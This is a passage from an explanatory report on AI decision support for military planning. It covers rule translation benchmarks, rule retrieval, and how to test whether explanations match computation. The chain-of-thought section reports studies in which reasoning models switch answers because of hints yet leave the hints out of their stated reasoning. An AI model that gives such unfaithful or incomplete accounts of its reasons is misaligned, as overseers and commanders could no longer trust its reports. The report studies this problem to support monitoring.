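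Models score lower on hard sets than they would on everyday questions, and with 35 tax cases the uncertainty is about 16 points either way. The differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

| Model and hard set | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog, after seeing worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, income tax | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| o3, baggage fees | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
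| GPT-5.1, income tax | 15.9% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.1, baggage fees | 28.4% | 40.2% | 52.3% |

Baggage rules are tables of weights, sizes and prices, and o3 got about nine in ten right once it had seen a few translated examples. The examples didn't help it with tax, and no method was best throughout. Rule 4 is more like a baggage rule than like the tax code, so a legal adviser who translates a few rules carefully might make the rest much easier to translate.

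Most of the errors were wrong answers, often from Prolog programs that ran without raising an error. Translation also left more blanks, because some programs failed to run, while direct answering made more mistakes. Dou and colleagues scored a blank as an error, which is fair for a tax return. For a military staff, a clause that fails to run is much safer than one that runs and wrongly reports "permitted", because the failure sends the rule back to a person.

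Such mistakes are hard to catch, as the benchmark's reference programs show. A model wrote each program, and the researchers kept it if it ran and gave the correct answer, checking only a sample by hand. On a yes-or-no question, a faulty translation can still give the right answer. Someone encoding Rule 4 should therefore test it on invented cases on either side of every boundary, such as 499 and 501 metres or a minute before and after an approval expires, and have the legal adviser read the clause.

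In a follow-up called *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the rules in a file that the model could search and read in parts, instead of giving it the whole text at once. The model could also run calculations. With the better of two such set-ups, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. Smaller open models, which anyone can download, got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and every open model dropped to nearly zero on baggage fees while processing far more text. Some of the failures may be timeouts, since a case that took longer than ten minutes counted as wrong. Still, the drop matters for a headquarters with a poor network connection, which may have to run a small model on its own computer.

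Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, and the follow-up ran the two GPT models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so current systems may score higher. The researchers still warn against using language models as autonomous decision-makers in law, tax or similar high-stakes matters.

Researchers test models on civilian law instead of rules of engagement partly because so few people may see the real rules. Even the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* omits important parts of the US standing rules because they are classified SECRET. Civilian law can be harder to apply because its rules are longer. The tax rules in DeonticBench run to about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while Cole and colleagues ask for succinct rules of engagement. In other respects civilian law is easier. A tax case gives the taxpayer's income as a fact, but a military staff has only an estimated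 0.82 probability that a road is clear. Tax cases also have exact answers, unlike judgments about hostile intent. Immigration appeals are more like military decisions because officials weigh several factors, but those officials work from a written file and can ask for more evidence. A model that scores well on all four kinds of civilian case has therefore shown that it can apply stated rules to stated facts, which would help with Rule 4 but do little for Rule 2.

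### Searching for a rule or checking every rule

Many systems skip the translation and apply retrieval-augmented generation to the text of the rules. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, where drones, ground vehicles and robots carry out typed commands. The system has ten rules of engagement, ten rules on workflow and ten on what each machine can do. For each command, a search program scores all thirty rules by how similar their wording is to the command's and passes the top three to a language model, which drafts a plan. A check called JudgeLLM then passes or fails the plan.

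One of their test commands shows the risk: "Send all assets to the east gate immediately." One of the two similarity measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both. Applied by itself to the published rules, it gives these scores:

| Rule | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain at least one asset assigned to each gate at all times | all, to, gate | 3/16 = 0.188 |
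| Low-battery assets must return to base or be replaced | assets, to | 2/15 = 0.133 |
| Do not assign critical tasks to assets with degraded communications | assets, to | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Do not redeploy all assets unless a confirmed threat requires it | all, assets | 2/17 = 0.118 |

Ranked by word overlap alone, the rule that most directly forbids the command comes fourth, behind one about batteries and one about radios. The full system adds a second measure that tolerates small differences in wording, so its ranking may differ. Even with word overlap alone, the model would receive the rule about keeping every gate covered, which might be enough. But all thirty rules come to fewer than 300 words, so the system could have given the model all of them.

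This problem is worse in the evacuation. A planner searching for rules about "a convoy through the town to the hospital" will probably not retrieve Rule 4, because the request doesn't mention the school shown on the map. Software that matches meanings instead of words would have the same problem unless someone added the school to the query. The trace wouldn't reveal the omission, because it would show three retrieved rules, all satisfied.

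A logic check tests every encoded rule against the facts, so it would find Rule 4 however the staff phrased the request. It depends on the rule being encoded correctly and the map being right, but it can list every rule it tested, including those that did not apply. A system that retrieves rules should at least list the ones it left out. A program can also combine the two methods by testing every clause, then retrieving the full text and commentary for any that return "undecided" so that the person who has to judge can read them.

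JudgeLLM is the same language model as the planner with a different prompt. Solanki and colleagues call its verification independent, but a model that misreads a rule when it plans is likely to misread it again when it checks. They tested four small open models on ten commands, with these results:

- Gemma-2B, the smallest, completed all ten under both of their scoring methods, in 4.17 seconds on average.
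- LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on 80% by the judge's verdict and on 70% by a stricter count that required every rule and action to be correct.
- Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, and failed every command involving an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a policy conflict.

These results cannot show that the system reliably stops rule-breaking. Only one of the ten commands was labeled an explicit policy violation, and a system that failed a quarter of the time would still get ten out of ten in about 6% of trials. The more lenient score is the judge's, and the researchers say the judge could accept a plan that sent several machines to the east gate and left other gates uncovered, if the system still met its overall monitoring aims. The checkpoint was a simulation without sensor noise or an enemy, and no command forced a decision to shoot. One of its rules of engagement allows violent force once sensor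 evidence confirms hostile intent, so the test took for granted the step that Rule 2 leaves to a person.

### Formal rules and human judgement

Some critics think rules of engagement already leave too little room for judgement, and software that applies them in milliseconds could make this worse. Amore (2013), in *Rules of Engagement*, gives the example of the battle of Ganjgal in Afghanistan, where First Lieutenant Michael Johnson, surrounded and under fire, radioed the enemy's coordinates and asked for artillery. Commanders at the operations centre refused. Amore considers the request lawful and argues that the rules of engagement, together with a misapplication of the law of armed conflict, contributed to soldiers' deaths. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) covers more recent criticism of the rules by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Human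 Rights Watch warned the same day that such remarks can appear to play down legal limits that protect civilians.

Ganjgal supports both sides of the argument. An officer far from the fighting may refuse a request even faster if the screen shows "forbidden". But if the officers at Ganjgal misapplied the law, a check that had to name the paragraph and the unmet condition would have given Johnson something specific to dispute over the radio.

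The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the strongest claim for formal rules, in a 2009 book that Schieman discusses. Arkin argues that machines could follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers because machines feel no fear, anger or frustration. He cites a US Army survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed tolerance for the abuse of civilians, and concludes that machines need only behave better than soldiers do. Schieman replied in 2022 that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, and that machines have generally lacked this understanding. Language models now discuss legal concepts fluently, but the DeonticBench results show that they can reason fluently and still misapply a rule.

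For a decision-support system, most of the danger comes from how the clauses are drafted. A staff that dislikes seeing "undecided" may replace "demonstrated hostile intent" with "closer than 100 metres and ignoring a warning". The escort then has a clear rule that could get a deaf driver killed. The software applies the clause correctly, but somebody removed the judgement months earlier, perhaps without noticing. Comparing each clause with its source paragraph would reveal the change, which is a good reason to keep the source in the record.

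Strict enforcement can also leave a mission with no way to proceed. However, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations that included casualty evacuation, four in five episodes in which its monitor refused an action still reached a compliant outcome.

### Rules of engagement for the AI system itself

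Rules of engagement could also limit the software that plans the mission. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, attributes states' interest in guiding principles to the lack of a legal framework made for military AI and to doubts about how existing law applies. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes using rules of engagement to turn such principles into instructions. Armed forces already use these rules, which combine political, military and legal considerations, and commanders can adapt them to each mission.

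Vestner suggests that the rules could specify the area in which operators may use a system, the tasks they may give it, and how closely a person must control it. They could also set time limits, require the system to flag unexpected events, and state when an operator must refer a decision to a superior or consult a lawyer. For the evacuation, one such rule might read, "The planning system may rank routes only on images less than 60 minutes old, and may not send movement orders." Software can check both conditions. The trace would need a "permitted by" link from the recommendation itself, since the rule governs how the system produced it. At 14:00 the drone image is 40 minutes old and the ranking complies, but by 14:20 the image is 60 minutes old and the ranking no longer complies.

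The proposal is limited partly because rules of engagement begin with a mission, which is too late to decide how a manufacturer tests its software or what error rate is acceptable. Because they are generally secret, outsiders cannot check whether their limits on AI are adequate. Allies may also set different rules for the same shared system. Vestner presents rules of engagement as a complement to policy and regulation at higher levels.

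## Checking that the explanation matches the computation

Suppose the planning system recommends Option A with this rationale: "Take the north road. A drone image shows it clear, and the weather report forecasts a dry afternoon." An analyst who checks the sources will find that both exist and contain what the rationale attributes to them. But the scoring formula has no term for weather, and the program that ranked the options never read the weather report. A language model wrote the rationale afterwards and mentioned the weather because people often do when they justify a choice of road.

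The second sentence describes the weather correctly, but the weather played no part in the recommendation. An explanation is unfaithful if it cites a factor that didn't affect the output or omits one that did. This rationale also omits the commander's weights, although changing the weights alone could put any of the three options first.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the system's computation, as distinct from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. The way a tester can check for faithfulness depends on how the system reaches its answer.

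### Systems that keep their own working

The easiest systems to check are those that follow written rules, because they can print the steps they took. When the program applies Rule 4 to a detour for Option B, it can produce this record:

| Condition in the clause | What the program found |
|---|---|
| The action involves an armed escort | Yes, two escort vehicles in the plan |
| Distance to a school | 460 metres, to the playground fence on the map |
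| Distance is below 500 metres | Yes |
| Brigade has approved | No record found |
| Brigade has refused | No record found |
| Verdict | Permitted if approved |

Logicians call such a record a derivation. It is faithful because the program reached its verdict by exactly these steps. The weighted sum has an even shorter derivation, consisting of three products and a total. CADET's chain from a refuelling task up to an attack is also a derivation.

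A derivation shows that the program followed its rules, but the rules may be wrong. If the drafter typed 50 metres instead of 500, the record would accurately show how the program reached "permitted" for a route that the real rule forbids. A derivation should also include the searches that found nothing, because two of the five conditions above depend on them. A long derivation has to be shortened before anyone will read it, and the person or program shortening it may leave out the step that mattered.

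Language models can gain some of this transparency by translating a question into a program, as in the DeonticBench tests, because the program then determines the answer. How the model produces the translation remains unexplained, though, and Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that one such method, Faithful CoT, does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where such translation isn't feasible.

### Forcing the rival option

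Commanders usually want to know why the system recommended one option over another, such as the north road rather than the helicopter. A contrastive explanation answers that question. If the system ranks options by a weighted sum, the explanation is the difference between the two options' weighted scores on each criterion.

| Criterion | A's advantage over B | A's advantage over C |
|---|---|---|
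| Time | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Safety | +0.66 | +0.66 |
| Disruption | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.66 | +0.76 |

Option A is better than the helicopter because it is quicker and safer, although the helicopter would attract less notice in the town. It is better than the convoy through the town because it is safer and quieter, although it is slower. The reasons for choosing Option A therefore depend on the alternative, so a single list of its good points does not properly explain why it was chosen over either one.

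An automated planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and it may never have worked out the rival plan in full. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes two ways to answer a question about such a plan. Software can build a plan that has the property the user asked about and show that it misses a goal or is worse in some other way. It can also add the user's condition to the planning model, run the planner again and report how the new plan differs. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) uses this second approach. To explain why the convoy needs eight ambulances, for example, the software would limit the planner to four. The new plan would deliver the last patients after 380 minutes, 20 minutes past the 6-hour deadline.

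This comparison is better evidence than a paragraph about ambulances because the same planner computed both plans under the same goals and costs. But someone has to turn the commander's question into a condition for the planner. "Why not use the helicopter?" could mean flying all thirty patients or only the worst injured. Forcing the mixed plan might also produce something better than Option A, which would mean the original search missed it.

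The comparison also depends on the planning model being accurate. If the model lacks Rule 4, forcing Option B will make the town route look unobstructed. The same survey describes "model reconciliation", which explains a plan by bringing the user's understanding of the situation closer to the system's. A staff should be wary of this, because an analyst who disagrees with the system about the north road may be right. The survey also considers changing the system's model, which could lead to explanations that people can act on, such as "Option B becomes available if brigade approves the escort". It found no explanations of this kind in AI planning at the time.

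### Removing one input

The removal test needs no access to the program's workings. A tester deletes or changes one input, runs the system again and sees whether the recommendation changes. If *f* is the planner and *X* is the full set of inputs, an item *x* was decisive when

*f*(*X* without *x*) ≠ *f*(*X*)

The table shows the test on the evacuation. Without the image, A's safety score falls from 8.2 to 5.0.

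| Inputs | A | B | C | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | A |
| Without the drone image | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | C |
| Without the weather report | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | A |
| Without the patrol report | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | A |

Without the drone image, Option B has the highest score, but Rule 4 bars its escort until brigade approves, so the system recommends the helicopter instead. The original recommendation therefore depended on the image. Removing the weather report changes neither the recommendation nor any of the scores, so the staff should delete the "rests on" link that cites it in the rationale. The patrol report, which the fusion program ignores as too old, also had no effect.

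The staff can learn more by changing an input than by deleting it. Option A ranks above the helicopter option until Option A's safety score falls below about 5.7, which corresponds to a 57% chance that the road is clear. A commander can use that figure to decide whether a second drone flight is worth the delay.

The tester also has to know what value the program substitutes for a missing item. Here it uses a 0.5 chance that the road is clear. A program that fills gaps with zero, as the counterinsurgency ontology does by default, would give the north road a safety score of 0 and make the image look far more important than it was. Replacing the image with a picture of another road can also mislead, since the system might respond to something in the new picture.

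### Where the removal test misleads

Redundant evidence can hide an influence. Suppose the unit replaces the fusion program with a neural network trained on past convoys. The network also gives the north road 8.2 for safety, but it uses both the image and the patrol report.

| Evidence available | Safety score for A | Total for A | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 | 6.6 | C |
| Patrol report only | 7.0 | 7.2 | A |
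| Drone image only | 8.0 | 7.5 | A |
| Both | 8.2 | 7.6 | A |

Removing either item leaves Option A in first place, so a tester who removes one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Removing both shows that the recommendation depended on having at least one of them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. The tester has to choose groups of inputs whose information is likely to overlap, such as all the reports about one road or all the reports that derive from one picture.

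Inputs that work only in combination cause the opposite error. Suppose the original fusion program needs a location file to tell which road the image shows. Deleting either the image or the file lowers the safety score by 3.2 points. Adding the two results gives 6.4 points, although the evidence contributed only 3.2. Conditional steps can also mislead testers. If the planner reads the weather report only when it is about to recommend a flight, deleting the report has no effect while Option A leads. The report did not influence today's recommendation, but it would be wrong to conclude that the planner ignores the weather.

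Random variation matters most with language models, which may give different answers to the same input. Suppose a language-model planner recommends Option A in 80% of runs on identical inputs. If a tester runs it once, deletes an item it ignores and runs it again, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that only one of the two runs will recommend Option A. Repeating the runs helps distinguish the effect of a deletion from chance. If the planner picks Option A in 16 of 20 runs with everything present, 13 of 20 without the weather report and 3 of 20 without the image, the image clearly matters, but the drop of three runs without the weather report could easily be chance.

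Khan and Bhuyan avoided this problem by making the model always choose its most probable next word when they tested whether planting words in documents changed its citations. In one version of the experiment, they replaced a passage with one from an unrelated question before planting the words. To separate the effects of the two changes, they made the replacement alone in 7,625 cases, and the models cited the new passage in 17 of them. They recommend reporting the unedited baseline whenever a test edits an input and counts the changes. For the evacuation, that means running the planner several times on untouched inputs before deleting anything.

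### Dividing the credit for a learned score

Feature attribution gives each input a share of a model's output. One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players. In this use, the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. For an input *i*,

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

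Here *n* is the number of inputs, *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in the set *S* are available, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in that set. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The result is the average change in the score when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one by one.

The neural network has two inputs, an image and a patrol report, which can be added in either order. Adding the image first raises the safety score from 5.0 to 8.0, and adding the patrol report then raises the score to 8.2. Adding the patrol report first raises the score from 5.0 to 7.0, and adding the image then raises the score to 8.2.

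φ(image) = ½ · 3.0 + ½ · 1.2 = 2.1

φ(patrol) = ½ · 2.0 + ½ · 0.2 = 1.1

The method gives the image and its location file 1.6 each, which corrects the double counting. These shares add up to 3.2, the difference between the score with no evidence and the score with both items.

These numbers explain the safety score, but the recommendation depends on the weighted total. Safety has a weight of 0.3, so the image contributes 0.63 to Option A's total and the patrol report contributes 0.33. Neither contribution alone accounts for Option A's lead of 0.76 over the helicopter, but together they do. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of inputs, so programs usually estimate it from a sample. The method also has the same problem of deciding what the model receives when an input is absent. An attribution of 2.1 would show an analyst that the image strongly influenced the network, but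 not whether the network responded to the open road or to the shadow of a tree.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is harder to explain because an agent's choice at one moment depends on what it expects to happen much later. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) lists several approaches, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of a situation that the agent attends to, and reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected reward into components. For a river crossing, these might be points for units across the bridge and points lost for casualties. The paper adds COViz, a visual method that shows the outcome of the agent's decision, and recommends pairing it with methods that present the agent's motivation.

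Two studies tested whether such displays help people understand an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 non-experts on a simple strategy game. Participants understood the agent significantly better than the control group only when they had both a saliency map and bars showing the expected rewards. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets users ask why an agent takes an action, why it does not take another and when it would take the first. The paper reports that the tool promoted trust and understanding better than a leading text-based method, in tests that included a taxi simulation and drug recommendations for HIV patients. Neither result shows that the explanations match the agent's computation, since people may also trust a clear picture that misrepresents the agent.

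In 2021, engineers at the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could play the enemy credibly in a maritime wargame for analysing courses of action. They drew up prototype displays for mission planners and for the people who train agents, including heat maps of the agent's paths, pictures of the network's weight matrices and graphs of ablation tests. The heat maps show where the ships went, but a planner still has to guess why. The ablation graphs come closest to a removal test, because they show how performance changes when an input or component is removed.

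*Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024), a later study from the center, describes training a friendly agent against the enemy one and watching them play. The researchers saw behaviour that indicated two principles of war, economy of force and mass. The observation is useful, but "mass" is the observers' name for a pattern. The agent may have concentrated its ships because doing so happened to produce something the scoring rewarded. A staff that copied the word into a rationale would be attributing to the agent a reason that nobody had tested.

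Software can record every action an agent considered and the weight it gave each one, and some methods also allow a look at the futures they simulated. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) similarly warns that these records do not directly show why the agent made a particular decision.

Ablation gives stronger evidence. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers removed knowledge from agents that defend a simulated computer network. For one agent, removing the knowledge of which machines the attacker had reached lowered the mean reward from about −18 to −781, while removing the knowledge of which machines the attacker had scanned lowered it only to −45. The researchers also included an input that this agent does not use, which can serve as a check on the method because removing it should change nothing. These figures are averages over many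 games, and an input that matters a great deal on average can have no effect on a particular recommendation, so a staff would still need to run the removal test on its current plan.

### What language models leave out of their reasons

A language model generates its reasons as text, just as it generates its answer, so the wording alone cannot show which reasons influenced the answer. Reasoning models write a long passage of working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this looks more like a derivation. Researchers test whether the chain of thought is faithful by running the removal test in reverse. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. In those cases, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

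Young did this with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and another model judged whether the working acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied little with the size of the model but a lot with the type of hint. The table pairs three types of hint with things that might appear in a staff's input.

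| Hint | Acknowledged | A possible equivalent in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | The system's previous recommendation, still in its input |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | A note that the brigade commander favours the north road |
| Hidden data labels this as the correct answer | 69.9% | A map layer with the label "approved route" |

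Two other hints, presented as the grading key or stolen answers, had rates just under 80%. The low rate for the model's own earlier choice is a problem for planning because staffs rerun their systems as reports arrive. An old recommendation could keep influencing the new one while the rationale cites only the latest image.

Young also searched for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young reads this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to explain what influenced them, so brevity may explain part of the gap. Either way, a system that shows the commander only the final text will omit more than one that keeps the working.

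The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second classifier, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three judge models, gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, compared with 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. No person labeled a sample of the cases. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance.

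Other studies also found omissions, but at different rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models named the cue more often than seven ordinary models did, with large differences between cues. In pairs of answers from the same model where only one named the cue, the answer that omitted it was shorter in 69% to 82% of pairs, depending on the model, so a staff that selects for brief rationales may also be selecting for omissions. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Good evidence is a helpful hint, so a rationale might be least likely to mention evidence that improved the answer.

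*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which reports experiments on small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, raises a serious objection to counting mentions. It argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and the written argument might then decide the answer. The account would be true but incomplete. The omission still matters to an investigator, because a note about the brigade commander's preference is what they would want to find.

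*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a test that does not depend on mentions. It argues that in faithful reasoning, the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written working. The working must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer, and necessary, meaning that the model did not bypass it and answer directly from the prompt. A tester could check for necessity by altering the working, for example by changing "road clear" to "road blocked". If the model still recommends the north road, the working did not produce the recommendation.

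Much of this research aims at monitoring models for misbehaviour, and an incomplete account may still be useful for that.

### Officers rationalise too

Human explanations are also unreliable. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured those on the right, but none gave position as a reason. Similarly, an operations officer may prefer the north road because she drove it last week, but justify it to the commander by citing travel times. Commanders act on such explanations every day. Some people conclude that software should not have to meet a higher standard, since a staff that rejects the software will go back to human explanations that are no more faithful.

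This argument is a good reply to a demand for a complete account of every number in a neural network, since nobody could give one for a human brain either. It is a weaker reply to the removal test. Nobody can delete the drone image from an officer's memory and ask her again, but a staff that has kept the inputs can rerun a program without the image in seconds. Accepting an unfaithful explanation is easier to defend when there is no practical way to check it.

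An officer's habit of leaving something out affects one headquarters, and a commander who has worked with her for a year may know to ask about it. The same software may run in forty headquarters and would repeat the same omission in each, and an update can change its behavior overnight. An officer can also be held accountable for her advice in a way that software cannot.

In practice, the two kinds of explanation mix. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a player who defended an impossible plan because the machine had approved it, passing on a reason he had not checked. If an officer reads in the system's rationale that the forecast favours the north road and repeats this in a briefing, the commander hears the false reason from a trusted person. The removal test would have caught it before the briefing.

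### A free plan or a form that programs check

A staff can rely less on a model's stated reasons by having the model fill in a form that separate programs read and check, instead of letting it write the whole plan and its justification freely.

| Part of the recommendation | Model writes freely | Model fills a form that programs check |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and hours | Figures in the text | Result of an inventory check |
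| Rules of engagement | A rule that the model chose to cite | Verdict on every encoded clause, with the facts used |
| Ranking | The model's argument | Three scores, three weights and a sum |
| Purpose of each task | Included if the model mentions it | Always present, in the model's own words |
| Unusual options | Anything the model can describe | Only what the form has room for |

Small Wars Journal describes the Army staff college's planning tool, which gave the model the full exercise scenario, joint doctrine and guides to the enemy's forces. The tool used a spreadsheet whose first column labelled each entry as a phase, grid square, unit, task or purpose. These fixed labels let software read the entries reliably. The format also included a purpose, which COA-GPT's format for individual commands lacks.

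The model will nearly always fill in a required field, whether or not it had a reason. If it writes "protect the wounded" beside an escort, that doesn't show that this purpose led it to include the escort. Entries that a program acts on, such as the number of ambulances, demonstrably affect the result, but an entry that only people read is still a rationale. Staff can tell which kind an entry is by changing it and rerunning the checks. The trace should label entries that have no effect as the model's own statements.

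The form also doesn't show why the model proposed only these three options. If the model missed the option of flying the worst injured and driving the rest, every check will pass and the trace won't show the omission. Free drafting is better for finding such options, so a staff could let the model draft freely first and then require it to enter each option in the form. The scoring program would rank the options, and the staff would keep the free text on file as a source of ideas.

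Separating the parts also makes later checks easier. Marathe, who manages COA-GPT, told the U.S. Army that the system's architecture lets researchers swap components without rebuilding it. A tester could replace the language model, keep the inputs and checking programs the same, and see whether Option A still comes first. But every swap makes the earlier removal tests out of date, because they were run on a system the staff no longer uses.

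## Showing the trace to a commander who has little time

Even after a tester has deleted the links that did not affect the ranking, the trace for Option A is too long for a commander in a hurry. The display has to show a few links first and keep the rest one step away. Whoever picks those few has some influence over the decision, so there needs to be a reason for showing each one first.

### Five lines for Option A

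| Line | Text on the screen at 14:00 | What opens behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Option A: escorted convoy on the north road | The scores, the weights and who set them |
| Goal | Thirty wounded in hospital within 6 hours, little disruption to the town | The sentence in the commander's intent |
| Deciding evidence | One drone image, 40 minutes old. Without it, the system recommends the helicopter. | The image, the software's label, the calculation and the reports it did not use |
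| Rule that needs judgement | Rule 2: the escort may use force only against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The convoy commander judges. | The rule's text, version and conditions |
| Best rival | Option C, helicopter: quieter, but slower and less safe. Option B needs brigade's approval. | The difference on each criterion, and Rule 4 |

The third line comes from the removal test, so the weather report doesn't appear. The age of the image should keep updating while the screen is open, because a commander who returns to it at 14:15 is relying on an image that is 55 minutes old.

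The last line shows the helicopter because it can go now. Option B has the second-highest score, 6.9 against the helicopter's 6.8, but its convoy cannot leave until brigade answers, so it appears with that condition. A program that always printed the runner-up would offer the commander an option they can't use yet. If the commander didn't set the weights, the screen also needs a sixth line to show that.

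### What the Navy put behind the first screen

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the programme produced for the two officers who direct a ship's air defence.

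Earlier tests had shown what goes wrong with experienced crews. They mixed up the numbers of aircraft on the radar, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and held on to their first assessment of a threat whatever came in afterwards. One panel of the new display, called Basis for Assessment, listed the evidence for the current assessment, the evidence against it, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume in order to accept it. The same four headings work for the north road:

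- **For:** the drone image shows the road open.
- **Against:** nothing on file. A driver's call about an overturned lorry would go here.
- **Unknown:** what lies under the trees.
- **Assumed:** nothing has changed since 13:20.

The commander can act on the fourth heading. In Morrison and colleagues' example, treating an aircraft as a threat may mean assuming that it carries a weapon, which a friendly aircraft can fly out and check. Here the commander can send the drone back to look again.

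The Navy designers also showed how old an alert was instead of when it arrived, because that was what officers wanted to know. They tiled the panels so that no window covered another. The evacuation display should do the same, with each source opening beside the five lines.

Eight expert teams tested an early version in simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft. Each team ran two scenarios with the display and two without. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario, and more often took defensive action against imminent threats in time. They did not issue more warnings or illuminate more aircraft with radar, which would have been provocative. The officers found the text-heavy panels harder to use than the graphical ones, but they rated Basis for Assessment as a substantial help when the data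 conflicted and they had time to read the panel. This is a good reason to put such a panel in the second layer.

The researchers tested only eight teams and could not measure what each panel contributed. The display also left most decisions to the officers, whereas the planner has already ranked the options. Even so, the officers asked for more control, including the ability to override the system's threat assessments. A commander who knows something about the north road should likewise be able to change the estimate and see the updated ranking, and the planner should keep both estimates.

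### Missing and classified links

A blank space on the screen looks the same whether a program searched and found nothing or never searched, so the screen should show different words for each case.

| What happened | What the screen shows | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The program checked every rule and none permits the action | "No rule found that permits this" | Legal adviser |
| Nobody ran the check | "Ambulances not checked against other commitments" | Logistics officer |
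| The commander may not see the source | "Restricted report, 2 hours old, grade B2" | The named officer who has read it |

The display can show that an item is missing only if it has a place for that item. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Army's staff college in which two students used AI agents to write a mission analysis briefing. The briefing lacked elements such as risk assessments because the students' instructions to the agents hadn't covered them. With a fixed heading for risk, a reader could have seen that the section was empty.

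If the recommendation depends on a restricted source, such as an intercepted radio message, the commander should know that. But a line reading "without this report, the system recommends the helicopter" reveals that the message was reassuring about the road. The officer who controls the source has to decide whether to release that much. If they decide not to, a cleared officer can do the check and put their name and the time on the screen.

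### Doubt without false precision

The fusion program's estimate of 0.82 depends on three inputs that nobody knows to two decimal places, and plausible changes to them move it as low as 0.69 or as high as 0.91. The first screen can therefore show "north road probably clear, roughly 70 to 90%". A separate sentence should say that confidence is low because there is only one image. The 0.82 and its inputs should appear only when the analyst opens the line about the road.

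The screen should also show the 57% threshold, below which the helicopter scores higher than Option A. Every value in the range is above it, so arguing about whether the chance is 75% or 85% would waste time. If the lorry driver's call came in, it would lower the estimate to 60% and Option A's total to 6.9, against the helicopter's 6.8. The inputs aren't precise enough for a difference of 0.1 to matter, so the screen should then show "no clear difference".

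It is uncertain how much confidence figures help. A 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues found that showing a system's confidence changed how much people trusted it but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

### An assistant that drew attention away

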